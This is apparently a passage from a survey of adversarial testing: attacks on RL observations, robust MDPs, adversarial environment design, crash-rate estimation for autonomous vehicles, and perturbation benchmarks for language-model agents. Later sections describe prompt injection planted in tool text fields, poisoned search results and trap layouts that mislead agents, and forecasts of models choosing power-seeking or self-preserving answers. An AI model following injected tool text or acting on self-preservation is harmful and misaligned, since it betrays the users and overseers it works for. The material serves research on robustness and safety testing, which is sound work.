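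| Attack | Changes the meaning of the scene | Follows from what the victim saw before | Stays close to the true scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small changes to pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted pedestrian | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| Imaginary drive | Yes | Yes | No |

The deleted pedestrian vanishes between two frames, which a victim with a good memory could notice. The imaginary drive has no such break, but one true observation exposes it. Sun and colleagues make the same objection to illusory attacks, and they say that finding an attack that does better on all three is an open problem. Starting early might help, because if the pedestrian never appears in the image, the victim has no disappearance to notice.

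In a driving simulator, deleting objects reduced an undefended agent's score from 40 to 10, and the imaginary drive reduced it to 6. Two defences that use recent observations to reconstruct the true image kept the score at around 20 against deletions. Against the imaginary drive they kept it at only around 5, probably because the recent observations they relied on were also false.

Sun and colleagues set a weaker standard of consistency than Franzmeyer and colleagues. They require only that each false state could have followed from the earlier ones, not that it appears as often as it would in reality. An attacker who made every traffic light appear green would meet this standard at each junction, but a victim that counted the green lights would eventually notice that there were too many.

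The "illusory" attack that *CIVA* (2026) includes as a baseline loosens the idea further. It penalises the visual distance between the false image and a prediction of the clean image. This makes each frame plausible but does not control how often different trajectories occur.

### Victims that do not know the dynamics

The KL condition compares attacked runs with the true distribution of normal runs, as if the victim knew that distribution exactly. Real agents have to learn what is normal, so an attack may escape notice even if it is far from perfect. If the attacker is already present during training, the victim may never learn what is normal. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes how random changes to a victim's observations during training give it a false picture of the dynamics. The attacker does not need to know the true dynamics.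 A victim trained this way has no clean record to compare later observations with, and might even find true ones suspicious.

Attackers usually have to learn the dynamics too. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who watches a system, builds a model of it, and then replaces its sensor readings with readings from the model. The victim has no model of the dynamics, only a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

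If V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, the victim can calculate at each step

> d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′).

In the true world, d averages close to zero for each pair of state and action, because the value of an action should equal its immediate reward r plus the discounted value of what follows. If the victim's estimates are wrong by at most e, the average is at most (1 + γ)e in size. Errors in the attacker's model push the average away from zero. Let Φ be the smallest such push for any state and action. Under attack, the average is then at least Φ − (1 + γ)e in size, so a threshold can separate the two cases if

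> Φ > 2(1 + γ)e.

The victim therefore needs to know its world better than the attacker does. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the learning time the victim needs grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time, and they confirm it in simulations of a walker moving unsteadily along a line of 11 positions. If the attacker intervenes only a tenth of the time, Φ has to be ten times as large.

The guarantee applies to averages over very long runs, so the alarm may come after the damage. The method also misses any error in the attacker's model that leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ is zero.

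Engineers who protect industrial control systems can also make the agent's own actions harder to anticipate. The simplest interception attack replays an old recording of normal operation. Each reading follows plausibly from the last, but the recording does not respond to what the agent is doing now. If the agent adds a small secret signal to its commands, as Rani and Franceschetti describe, it can check whether the signal's effects appear in the readings. An attacker who simulates the system live is harder to catch, and can also coordinate false readings with physical interference. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) calculates the best way to coordinate them when the attacker can adjust the interference in response to observations but fixes the changes to the readings in advance.

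## Environments designed to make agents fail

A tester who controls a driving simulator can change the road instead of falsifying the car's camera feed, as an attacker might. The tester might park a lorry across the lane before the run starts, reduce the grip of the road surface, or push the car sideways in the middle of a bend. If an algorithm searches for whichever choice makes the car crash, it is an adversary that designs the world, unlike the opponents in Go, which made moves within it.

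### Layout, physics and pushes

Parking the lorry is a choice of starting layout, and it counts as embedded because nothing breaks the simulator's rules afterwards.

If friction is a fixed number in the dynamics, reducing the road's grip changes the rules of the world, which is an outside edit. But a modeller can also make friction a state variable that keeps its starting value throughout the run, and an icy road is then another starting state. This is sensible for friction because real roads are sometimes icy. Gravity can be modelled the same way, but no road on Earth has 40% less gravity than another, so varying gravity that much creates starting states that don't exist in the real world. Timing also matters, because a car that drives onto a patch of ice meets an embedded change in friction, whereas a whole road turning icy between two time steps is an outside edit.

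The shove is an outside edit if nothing in the simulated world exerts the force. It is embedded if the simulator includes a source for it, such as a gust of wind that builds and fades by its own rules. A gust would also sway trees and push other vehicles, which could warn the car. A force without a source therefore tests how the car responds to a push, but not whether it could have anticipated one. Whether a change in friction or a shove is outside or embedded depends on what the modeller counts as part of the world.

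### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers rarely know the exact dynamics that a robot will meet. A *robust Markov decision process* deals with this by replacing the single dynamics P of an ordinary decision process with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫, which contains every version of the dynamics that the engineer wants to guard against. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Garud Iyengar and, at about the same time, Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya. The agent chooses a policy π, and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, then picks the transition probabilities in the set that are worst for that policy. The robust policy is the one that achieves

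> max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] ),

where the rewards r depend on both the policy and the dynamics, and γ discounts later rewards.

The can-collecting robot is a small example. When its charge is low, it can wait or search. A search succeeds with probability β; otherwise the battery runs flat and the robot loses 3 points. If a successful search brings in two cans, worth one point each, searching earns 2β − 3(1 − β) = 5β − 3 points on average. We assume that waiting earns half a point and ignore everything after this one decision.

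| Values of β in the uncertainty set | Worst case for searching | Worst case for waiting | Robust choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 only | 1.5 | 0.5 | Search |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Search |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Wait |

In every row, the robot is guaranteed to average at least the worst-case value of its choice, whichever β in the set is true. But if no real battery has a β below 0.8, the third set makes the robot guard against a battery that doesn't exist. If the true β is 0.9, the robot earns 0.5 each time by waiting when it could have averaged 1.5 by searching.

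### Uncertainty sets that include impossible physics

The drawback grows with the size of the set. Schott and colleagues note that a very large set forces the agent to prepare for highly unrealistic scenarios, and that its policy eventually becomes trivial, giving every action the same probability in every state. For example, if an adversary can choose which of two pedals is the brake after the driver has settled on a policy, the driver's best protection is to press each pedal half the time.

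A single impossible world can also make the equation useless for ranking policies. If the set includes dynamics under which every policy scores zero, and zero is the lowest possible score, then every policy has the same worst case. The same problem arises if a tester is allowed to blank a Life board.

Impossible physics can also enter a set unnoticed, through an assumption that makes the problem easier to solve. The classic algorithms assume *rectangularity*, which means that the dynamics can vary independently for each combination of state and action. Suppose a drone has 10 units of charge and has to fly to a building and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. One leg takes 6 units against the wind and 3 with it, so the round trip takes 9 units whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which is impossible in a steady wind even though each leg is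 realistic on its own. The worst case is then 12 units, more than the drone has, so it never takes off.

### Why a hostile designer builds unsolvable mazes

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called *unsupervised environment design*. A developer leaves some parameters of an environment free, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to produce worlds in which the agent can usefully train. Each completed world is a *level*. The free parameters can also be forces that change at every time step, so the framework covers pushes as well as layouts.

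The simplest algorithm, *domain randomisation*, picks the environment's parameters at random. Random blocks rarely line up into corridors, so an agent that trains among them learns little about mazes. A *minimax* designer instead gets more reward the worse the agent does. Its easiest solution is to wall off the goal, but then the agent fails whatever it does and has nothing to learn from.

Dennis and colleagues add a second agent to prevent this. Their method, PAIRED, calls the agent in training the *protagonist* and the second agent the *antagonist*. Both attempt the same level θ, and the designer's reward is the difference between their scores U:

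> Regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ).

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for reaching the goal, minus a small penalty for the time it takes. If the designer walls off the goal, the protagonist and antagonist both score 0, so the regret is 0. The regret is also 0 if both solve the maze equally fast. If only the antagonist solves it, and quickly enough to score 0.8, the regret is 0.8. In a longer maze that takes the antagonist more time, the regret might be only 0.5. The designer therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the designer has to build harder ones, so training gets progressively more difficult without anyone planning it.

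These three designers correspond to old rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation treats all possibilities as equally likely, as Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. The minimax designer matches Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which is also used in robust Markov decision processes. PAIRED approximates Leonard Savage's rule of minimising the largest regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that when every success is clearly better than every failure, Savage's rule chooses a policy that succeeds in every level where success is possible, if such a policy exists. Impossible levels don't affect the choice, because every policy has zero regret there.

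In the maze experiments, the designer placed the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time, and the agent could see only the area around it. After training, the researchers tested the agents on unfamiliar mazes drawn by a person. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at one difficult maze and 18% at another. Agents trained with the minimax designer succeeded in 10% of attempts at the first maze and never solved the second, and those trained with domain randomisation never solved either. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts apiece, so the percentages are rough.

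Dennis and colleagues also tested the method on a one-legged hopping robot whose joints the designer could twist at every time step. The designer began with a tenth of the robot's strength and gradually came to match it. After 300 rounds of training, the researchers removed the mechanism that restrained the designer. The minimax designer then kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED designer kept the task possible, and robots trained with it coped better with unfamiliar forces and masses.

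Regret also helps to show whether anyone could have avoided a crash that a tester staged with another vehicle. If a second agent avoids it in the same situation, the crash was avoidable. But a level that defeats both agents may be impossible or merely hard, and PAIRED gives the designer no credit for it either way. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average, but in a world with a lot of randomness the best run may just be lucky.

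Later research has focused on these estimates and on making the training stable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes changes, such as bonuses for more varied behaviour, that made PAIRED perform as well as rival methods that store and replay useful levels. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates of regret still fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse in larger environments. Their alternative estimate did better, particularly when combined with a designer that gets more frequent feedback while building a level.

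### Training against a force on the body

Three years before PAIRED, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues pushed simulated robots during training to prepare them for differences between the simulator and the real world (*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). They reasoned that an error in a simulator's physics has the same effect as an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts as a force on the robot's feet that opposes its motion. A robot that has learned to withstand well-chosen forces should therefore also withstand simulator errors that nobody anticipated.

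Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed on fixed points of the body, such as the foot of a hopping robot or the torso and both feet of a running one. It observed the robot's state at every step and was rewarded for whatever the robot lost. The two trained in turns, with one frozen while the other learned. Pinto and colleagues point out that an adversary in a simulator can have "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change the friction or the robot's mass. They also warn that an adversary with too much force can always win and make training unstable, a problem that Dennis and colleagues later addressed by using regret as the adversary's objective.

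Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without it for each of five tasks. Even without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best ordinary one in two tasks, with 5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot and 5,854 against 5,418 for a walking one. The other three tasks were tied or nearly tied. The difference was larger when the robots' mass or the friction was changed after training. When the friction changed, the scores of ordinary policies fell sharply, while those of adversarially trained policies generally fell less.

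The pushes were outside edits, since nothing in the simulated world exerted them, but they prepared the robots for heavier bodies and slippery floors, which do exist in the real world. An edit can therefore be useful in training without being realistic. Pushes can't imitate every error, though. A force on the foot can imitate the wrong friction, but an adversary that can push only on the foot can't imitate every effect of a heavier torso, and no push can imitate a faulty sensor.

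### Two test suites and a confusion of terms

Researchers used to test each robust algorithm in its own environments, which made results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 60 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics and control, and adds modules that disturb what the agent observes, the actions it takes or the environment itself. Standard algorithms did worse as random noise increased, especially if the noise appeared only after training. In one experiment, a language model acted as the adversary. It received the state and reward of a four-legged robot and returned a false state within set limits, which reduced the robot's performance more than random noise over the same range.

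In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu and colleagues distinguish internal shifts in the environment, which change the robot's own body or its dynamics, from external disturbances, which change the workspace around the robot. Krakovna and Kumar use "external" to mean something different.

| Disturbance | Term in *Robust Gymnasium* | In Krakovna and Kumar's sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second robot arm that gets in the way | External | Embedded, if the arm is there from the start and obeys the simulator's physics |
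| A table further from the robot than usual at the start | External | Embedded |
| The robot's legs change length during a run | Internal | External |

Even robustness researchers use "internal" and "external" inconsistently. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu and colleagues list gravity and wind as external factors, but then present an experiment that treats changes in both as an internal shift. They also count friction as external, whereas *RobustRLlib*, a more recent suite with two of the same authors, classes friction and gravity as internal. A claim that an agent withstands "external disturbances" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers changed, and when.

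In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a suite of 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, covering 273 disturbed conditions. For the main comparison, they trained 20 of these algorithms, mostly in undisturbed environments, then froze the resulting policies and tested them in 220 conditions at four levels of severity. Gravity, for example, differed from normal by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew, and the robust algorithms' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and a strong one 100.

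Algorithms sometimes did best against disturbances they were not designed for. In a separate test on the hopping robot, an algorithm that trains under randomly varied physics did best against changed physics, as expected, but also against delayed actions. One that trains against false observations also did best when the disturbance affected the robot's actions. Protection against one type of disturbance can therefore extend to another, but finding out where requires testing. Algorithms that train in deliberately disturbed environments, the group that includes Pinto and colleagues' method, gained an average of 6.6 points over the standard algorithms they build on.

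Combined disturbances lowered scores far more. When Chen and colleagues applied several disturbances at once to two of the strongest robust algorithms, both fell below half their undisturbed scores. For the hopping robot, the disturbance ranges came from work on a real humanoid. They included body parts up to 19% lighter or 17% heavier than normal, occasional shoves, and a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). A real robot could plausibly meet all of these together. The second task used an arm whose parts could weigh anything from 3% of normal to 32 times normal. Failure on that task is weaker evidence about real arms, because their parts don't vary that much in weight.

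The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. At the highest level tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. Altering the brightness changed the images seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance. For two of the disturbances, the researchers also had measurements from the real robot. Its delay of 83 milliseconds matched the second of the four levels, so they could tell which results reflected ordinary operation and which went beyond it. Few of the other conditions have real-world measurements to compare against.

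### Hostile environments for language-model agents

When a language-model agent works through software tools, its environment is mostly code and text, which other language models can write. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces this approach back to PAIRED. One system it describes writes code for new environments and keeps those that are novel and learnable. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the levels and the policies that must handle them, as a two-player zero-sum game. The goal is the best worst-case score, as with the minimax designer. This goal doesn't exclude impossible levels, so they have to be ruled out some other way.

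*ToolHazard* (2026) automatically generates environments for security testing. From a task description, a language model works out what the environment should contain and which operations it should allow, then writes and checks the code for the tools. ToolHazard inserts the attack into text fields that the environment's rules allow someone to fill in, leaving the harmless text around it in place. When the agent later looks up the record with an ordinary tool, it also reads the attacker's instructions. The attack is embedded as long as the attacker is someone who could really write in that field, such as a customer filling in a delivery note.

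*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) compares two ways of making an environment hostile: poisoning the content that tools such as search engines and citation indexes return, and building structural traps that exploit how the environment is connected. A simple trap would be a ring of documents that each refer the reader to the next. Five leading agents took part in more than 11,000 runs. Most of them entered the traps in nearly every run and wasted half of their allowed steps before they escaped or ran out of time. The few agents that resisted poisoned content still fell into the traps at high rates, so a defence against false text doesn't protect an agent from a misleading layout.

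The agents also judged claims partly by their tone. They rejected true statements with cautious wording, such as "results suggest", twice as often as true statements worded confidently. An attacker could exploit this by stating falsehoods confidently, and the agents might ignore an honest source for being careful.

Whether poisoned content is an embedded perturbation depends on how it gets into the tool's output. If an attacker publishes a false page and the search engine finds it, the page has to compete with others in the results, and the agent may find a source that contradicts it. A tester who replaces the search results on their way to the agent has made an outside edit, like someone who tampers with a camera feed. The agent may read the same words in both cases, but the tester's edit bypasses the search engine's ranking, which might have placed the page too low for the agent to see.

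## Estimating how often an agent will fail

An adversary that searches for an agent's weaknesses can show that the agent fails, but not how often it will fail in use. A tester can estimate that rate using embedded perturbations. Because the world itself produces them, each has some probability of occurring, which the tester can multiply by the probability that the agent then fails. This doesn't work for an arbitrary edit, such as blanking half of a camera image, because it has no such probability of occurring.

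The tester still has to find the probabilities. The rules of Life determine what a starting board leads to, but not how common that board is. For road traffic, the tester can get the frequencies from recordings of real drivers.

Measuring a car's crash rate by simply driving it takes too long. Human drivers on US highways average 479,000 miles between accidents, according to a figure cited in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). According to *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, evaluating an automated vehicle in natural traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles, and developers may have to start again whenever they change the software.

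### Importance sampling

Suppose another vehicle cuts in during 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 1% of cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one in a million encounters. A tester who simulates natural traffic needs about 100 million encounters to see 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value.

*Importance sampling* achieves the same precision with far fewer tests. The tester makes dangerous events common, then weights each test by the event's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. Here the tester stages a cut-in half the time.

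| Event | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| No cut-in | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |

About 10,000 of 20,000 tests then contain a cut-in, and about 100 of those end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0002, so together they have a weight of 0.02. Dividing that by 20,000 tests gives the true crash rate of one in a million. Testing with cut-ins at their natural frequency would take about 5,000 times as many encounters to produce 100 crashes.

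A test in which a lorry vanishes between two camera frames has a natural probability of zero, so its weight is also zero. A crash in such a test may expose a fault in the software, but it adds nothing to the estimated failure rate.

The ordinary encounters are necessary because the method is correct on average only if the tests can include every situation that could occur and cause a crash. Suppose the car also crashes in one of every 10 million encounters without a cut-in. The 10,000 ordinary tests have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a crash. If they did include one, its weight of almost 2 would raise the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is still *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate could be badly wrong. A tester therefore needs a rough idea of which encounters lead to crashes before choosing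 which ones to make more common in the tests.

### Traffic that is normal except at chosen moments

Real traffic involves many vehicles, each making a choice every second, and a test's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered choices. If a test alters 20 choices and each has a weight of either 0.5 or 1.5, the test's weight can range from about one millionth to 3,325. A few tests then dominate the average. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering very few choices.

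The researchers began with a model of normal traffic, based on recordings of drivers in Michigan. One of the two recording programmes covered 34.9 million miles. They selected highway driving in daylight on dry roads and calculated how often drivers took each of 33 actions in a given situation: changing lanes to the left or right, or accelerating or braking by one of 31 amounts. Every second, each simulated driver picks an action at random, with probabilities set by these frequencies.

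At every step, the method calculates a *criticality* for each action open to each nearby vehicle:

> criticality = natural probability of the action × probability that it leads to a crash with the car under test.

An action that drivers never take in that situation scores zero, however dangerous it would be. Only the vehicle with the highest total criticality may deviate from normal driving. With probability ε, it still drives normally. Otherwise, it picks among its dangerous actions in proportion to their criticality. For example, if its only dangerous action is a cut-in with a natural probability of 0.001, and ε is 0.5, the cut-in's probability rises to 0.5005 and its weight is about 0.002.

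Feng and colleagues estimated the crash probabilities using standard models of driving, because they did not assume they knew how the car under test would react. If those estimates are poor, the method needs more tests, but it remains unbiased because every natural action still has some chance of occurring.

The researchers tested two simulated cars, altering only about 1.7% of nearby vehicles' actions for the first and 1.5% for the second. The first car averaged 513,000 miles per accident, similar to human drivers, and the second averaged 1.54 million. In the altered traffic, the second car crashed in 4.6% of tests, each 400 metres long. As a check, the researchers also ran it in unaltered traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types in the altered traffic matched those in the unaltered traffic, within the precision of the estimates.

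### Learning when to intervene

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed ε with a neural network that sets the probability of the chosen vehicle making its dangerous move. Training penalizes the network more for crashes with larger weights, so it learns to produce a test in which no single crash dominates the estimate.

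Crashes are so rare that almost all the training data contains no useful information. *Dense reinforcement learning* keeps only the moments when the surrounding vehicles' actions could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins them together. In one experiment, the network's task was to make the car crash as often as possible. An ordinary learning algorithm made no progress, but the same algorithm succeeded after the researchers removed 99.3% of the time steps.

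But rewarding precise estimates made the estimated crash rate too low when the network's own choices also generated its training data. The network could reduce its penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and those crashes then stopped appearing in the data. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

The method was checked using 234 million simulated test drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million in the altered traffic. The car's crash rate was about 20,000 times as high in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed on the rate of each crash type, the difference in speed at impact and the distribution of near misses.

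The table shows how many tests each method needed for a margin of error of 30% of the estimate.

| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First simulated car, 2021 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Second simulated car, 2021 | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, 2023 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, 2023 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
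| Roundabout, 2023 | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, 2023 | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, 2023 | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The last two rows come from a real Lincoln car that drove on closed tracks among virtual vehicles. Feng and colleagues used a simplified traffic model to keep the number of tests manageable, so the much larger speed-up is not comparable with the others. Checking the result would have required 25 million track tests, which was not feasible. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the estimated crash rate leaves out mistakes its cameras might make in detecting other vehicles.

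### The likeliest path to failure

Engineers can't tell from a crash rate what to repair. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failure is almost always possible, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it. They therefore want the search to favour likely failures.

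The search uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn, and receives the reward log p(x | s), the logarithm of that disturbance's probability in state s. If the run ends in failure, the adversary gets a bonus; if not, it gets a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most probable failing run gets the highest total reward. For example, three events with a probability of 0.05 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 8,000, so a failure they cause would get a higher reward than one caused by a single swerve with a probability of one in a million.

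Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They reported the most likely near-collisions to the development team. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. As with regret in maze design, the second system's success shows that the failure was avoidable.

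Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings. Changing a sensor reading would normally be an external perturbation, but real sensors make errors at rates that engineers can measure. A change that imitates such an error therefore has a natural probability that the search can take into account. The search found collisions that happened because the car ignored anyone not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model of pedestrians is crude, since on average a pedestrian keeps walking whether or not a car is coming.

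Because the adversary is rewarded for likely disturbances, it may also learn to choose only those and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. In a pedestrian scenario that other learning methods could not solve, they found failures with Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to states it has already reached and explores from there.

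Even a successful search doesn't give the overall failure rate. A car might have a thousand other ways to crash, each slightly less likely than the one the search found, and together they could account for nearly all of its accidents.

Much recent work on driving tests aims to produce failures quickly. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes tests at junctions, lane changes and motorway ramps in which the tester can vary how aggressively other vehicles drive. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform that mixes real and virtual vehicles and makes them more aggressive when the car under test performs well. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning methods can actively expose failures. Raising the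 aggression until a car fails shows its limits, but the tester can estimate a crash rate from such tests only by recording how likely each manoeuvre is in real traffic and weighting the results accordingly.

### When the frequencies are wrong

If cut-ins really happen in 1 of 2,000 encounters instead of 1 of 10,000, the car in the worked example crashes five times as often as estimated. The tester can easily correct this error by recalculating the weights, because the car still crashes in 1% of cut-ins. An event that the traffic model leaves out is a bigger problem. In Feng and colleagues' 2021 model, the hardest braking was 4 metres per second squared. Cars can brake about twice as hard on a dry road, so real emergency stops had a weight of zero.

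Comparing weighted results with natural ones can't reveal such errors, because both use the same traffic model. Feng and colleagues checked the 2021 model separately by simulating about 20,000 kilometres of traffic, and found that speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings. But that check mostly tests ordinary driving, whereas a crash rate depends on what drivers do in rare situations.

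Natural frequencies also don't apply when someone is trying to cause a crash. In the worked example, a hostile driver who cuts in every time would hit the car in 1 of 100 encounters rather than 1 in a million. The cyclic attack on KataGo relied on positions that are rare in ordinary play. Against a deliberate attacker, a guarantee for the worst case within a set of disturbances is more useful than an average failure rate.

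### Rare failures of language models

Language-model agents have no equivalent of the recorded miles. Developers can build tests from records of real use, but nobody has measured how often agents in general come across a misleading web page or a malicious email. Attempts to estimate rare failures have mostly dealt with the simpler case of a model responding to a single prompt.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be a small model's most likely output when the input was random text from a known distribution. It compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Averaged over eight types of text, importance sampling had the smallest errors.

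*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports, however, that for the rarest outputs importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and split each rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method starts with a set of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target output. It then copies these, shifts the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold for closeness. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of seven thresholds, the estimated probability is 1 in 10 million.

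The shifted activations are outside edits, since no text may be able to produce them. To estimate their probability, Parulekar and Liu fit a statistical model to the activations that ordinary text causes, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that model fits. Their method was often more accurate than the best earlier activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The earlier method tends to overestimate, which they say may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks.

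In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict failures in large-scale use. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a harmful response, even if the model had not yet given one. Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

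Jones and colleagues found that the probability of the riskiest prompt in a sample causing a failure rises in a regular way as the sample grows. The logarithm of this probability shrinks in magnitude by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by another quarter gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for 10,000 prompts. In practice, they fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in each test.

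In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts (the developer's instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were accurate too, but Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

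Jones and colleagues see a trade-off between such forecasts and a direct search for harmful behaviour. A search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and it can miss others if it looks in the wrong place. The forecasts avoid the first problem, but they assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. They did not study what happens when people start using a model in new ways, or when attackers adapt their prompts to its responses.

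## Benchmarks that perturb language-model agents

Jones and colleagues' forecasts concern a model that answers a single prompt. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each depends on what its earlier actions produced. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how agents cope when something in that sequence goes wrong. They compare an agent's success rates on a set of tasks with and without a disturbance.

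### How a sandboxed agent works

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To make it an agent, a developer adds tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, and a program called a harness that connects the model to them. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as a request to look up a flight. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then chooses its next call. This continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of time or steps.

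Tests usually run the agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed computer environment where mistakes do no harm as long as the agent can't get out. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, for example, the agent works for an imaginary airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent solves a task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

Everything the model receives passes through the harness, so a tester who controls the harness can alter any of it. The tester can reword the customer's request, rename a tool, replace a list of flights with an error message, or discard an action before it takes effect. The harness also stores the conversation and resends it at every step, so the tester could change the record of what the agent has done. Someone would have to break into a real car's software to get this kind of access.

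### Tool faults, new formats and rewording

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models at Princeton University. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each of their three robustness scores is a ratio:

> robustness = min(success rate with the perturbation ÷ normal success rate, 1).

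An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 45% under a perturbation scores 0.75. The score is capped at 1, even if the agent does better under the perturbation. Chance can therefore lower an average score below 1 but can't raise it above 1, so a score of 0.98 is little evidence that the perturbation harmed performance.

*Fault robustness* concerns tools that fail. The harness simulates a problem in each call with probability 0.2, most often a timeout, a server error, a rate limit or a lost connection. It then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent.

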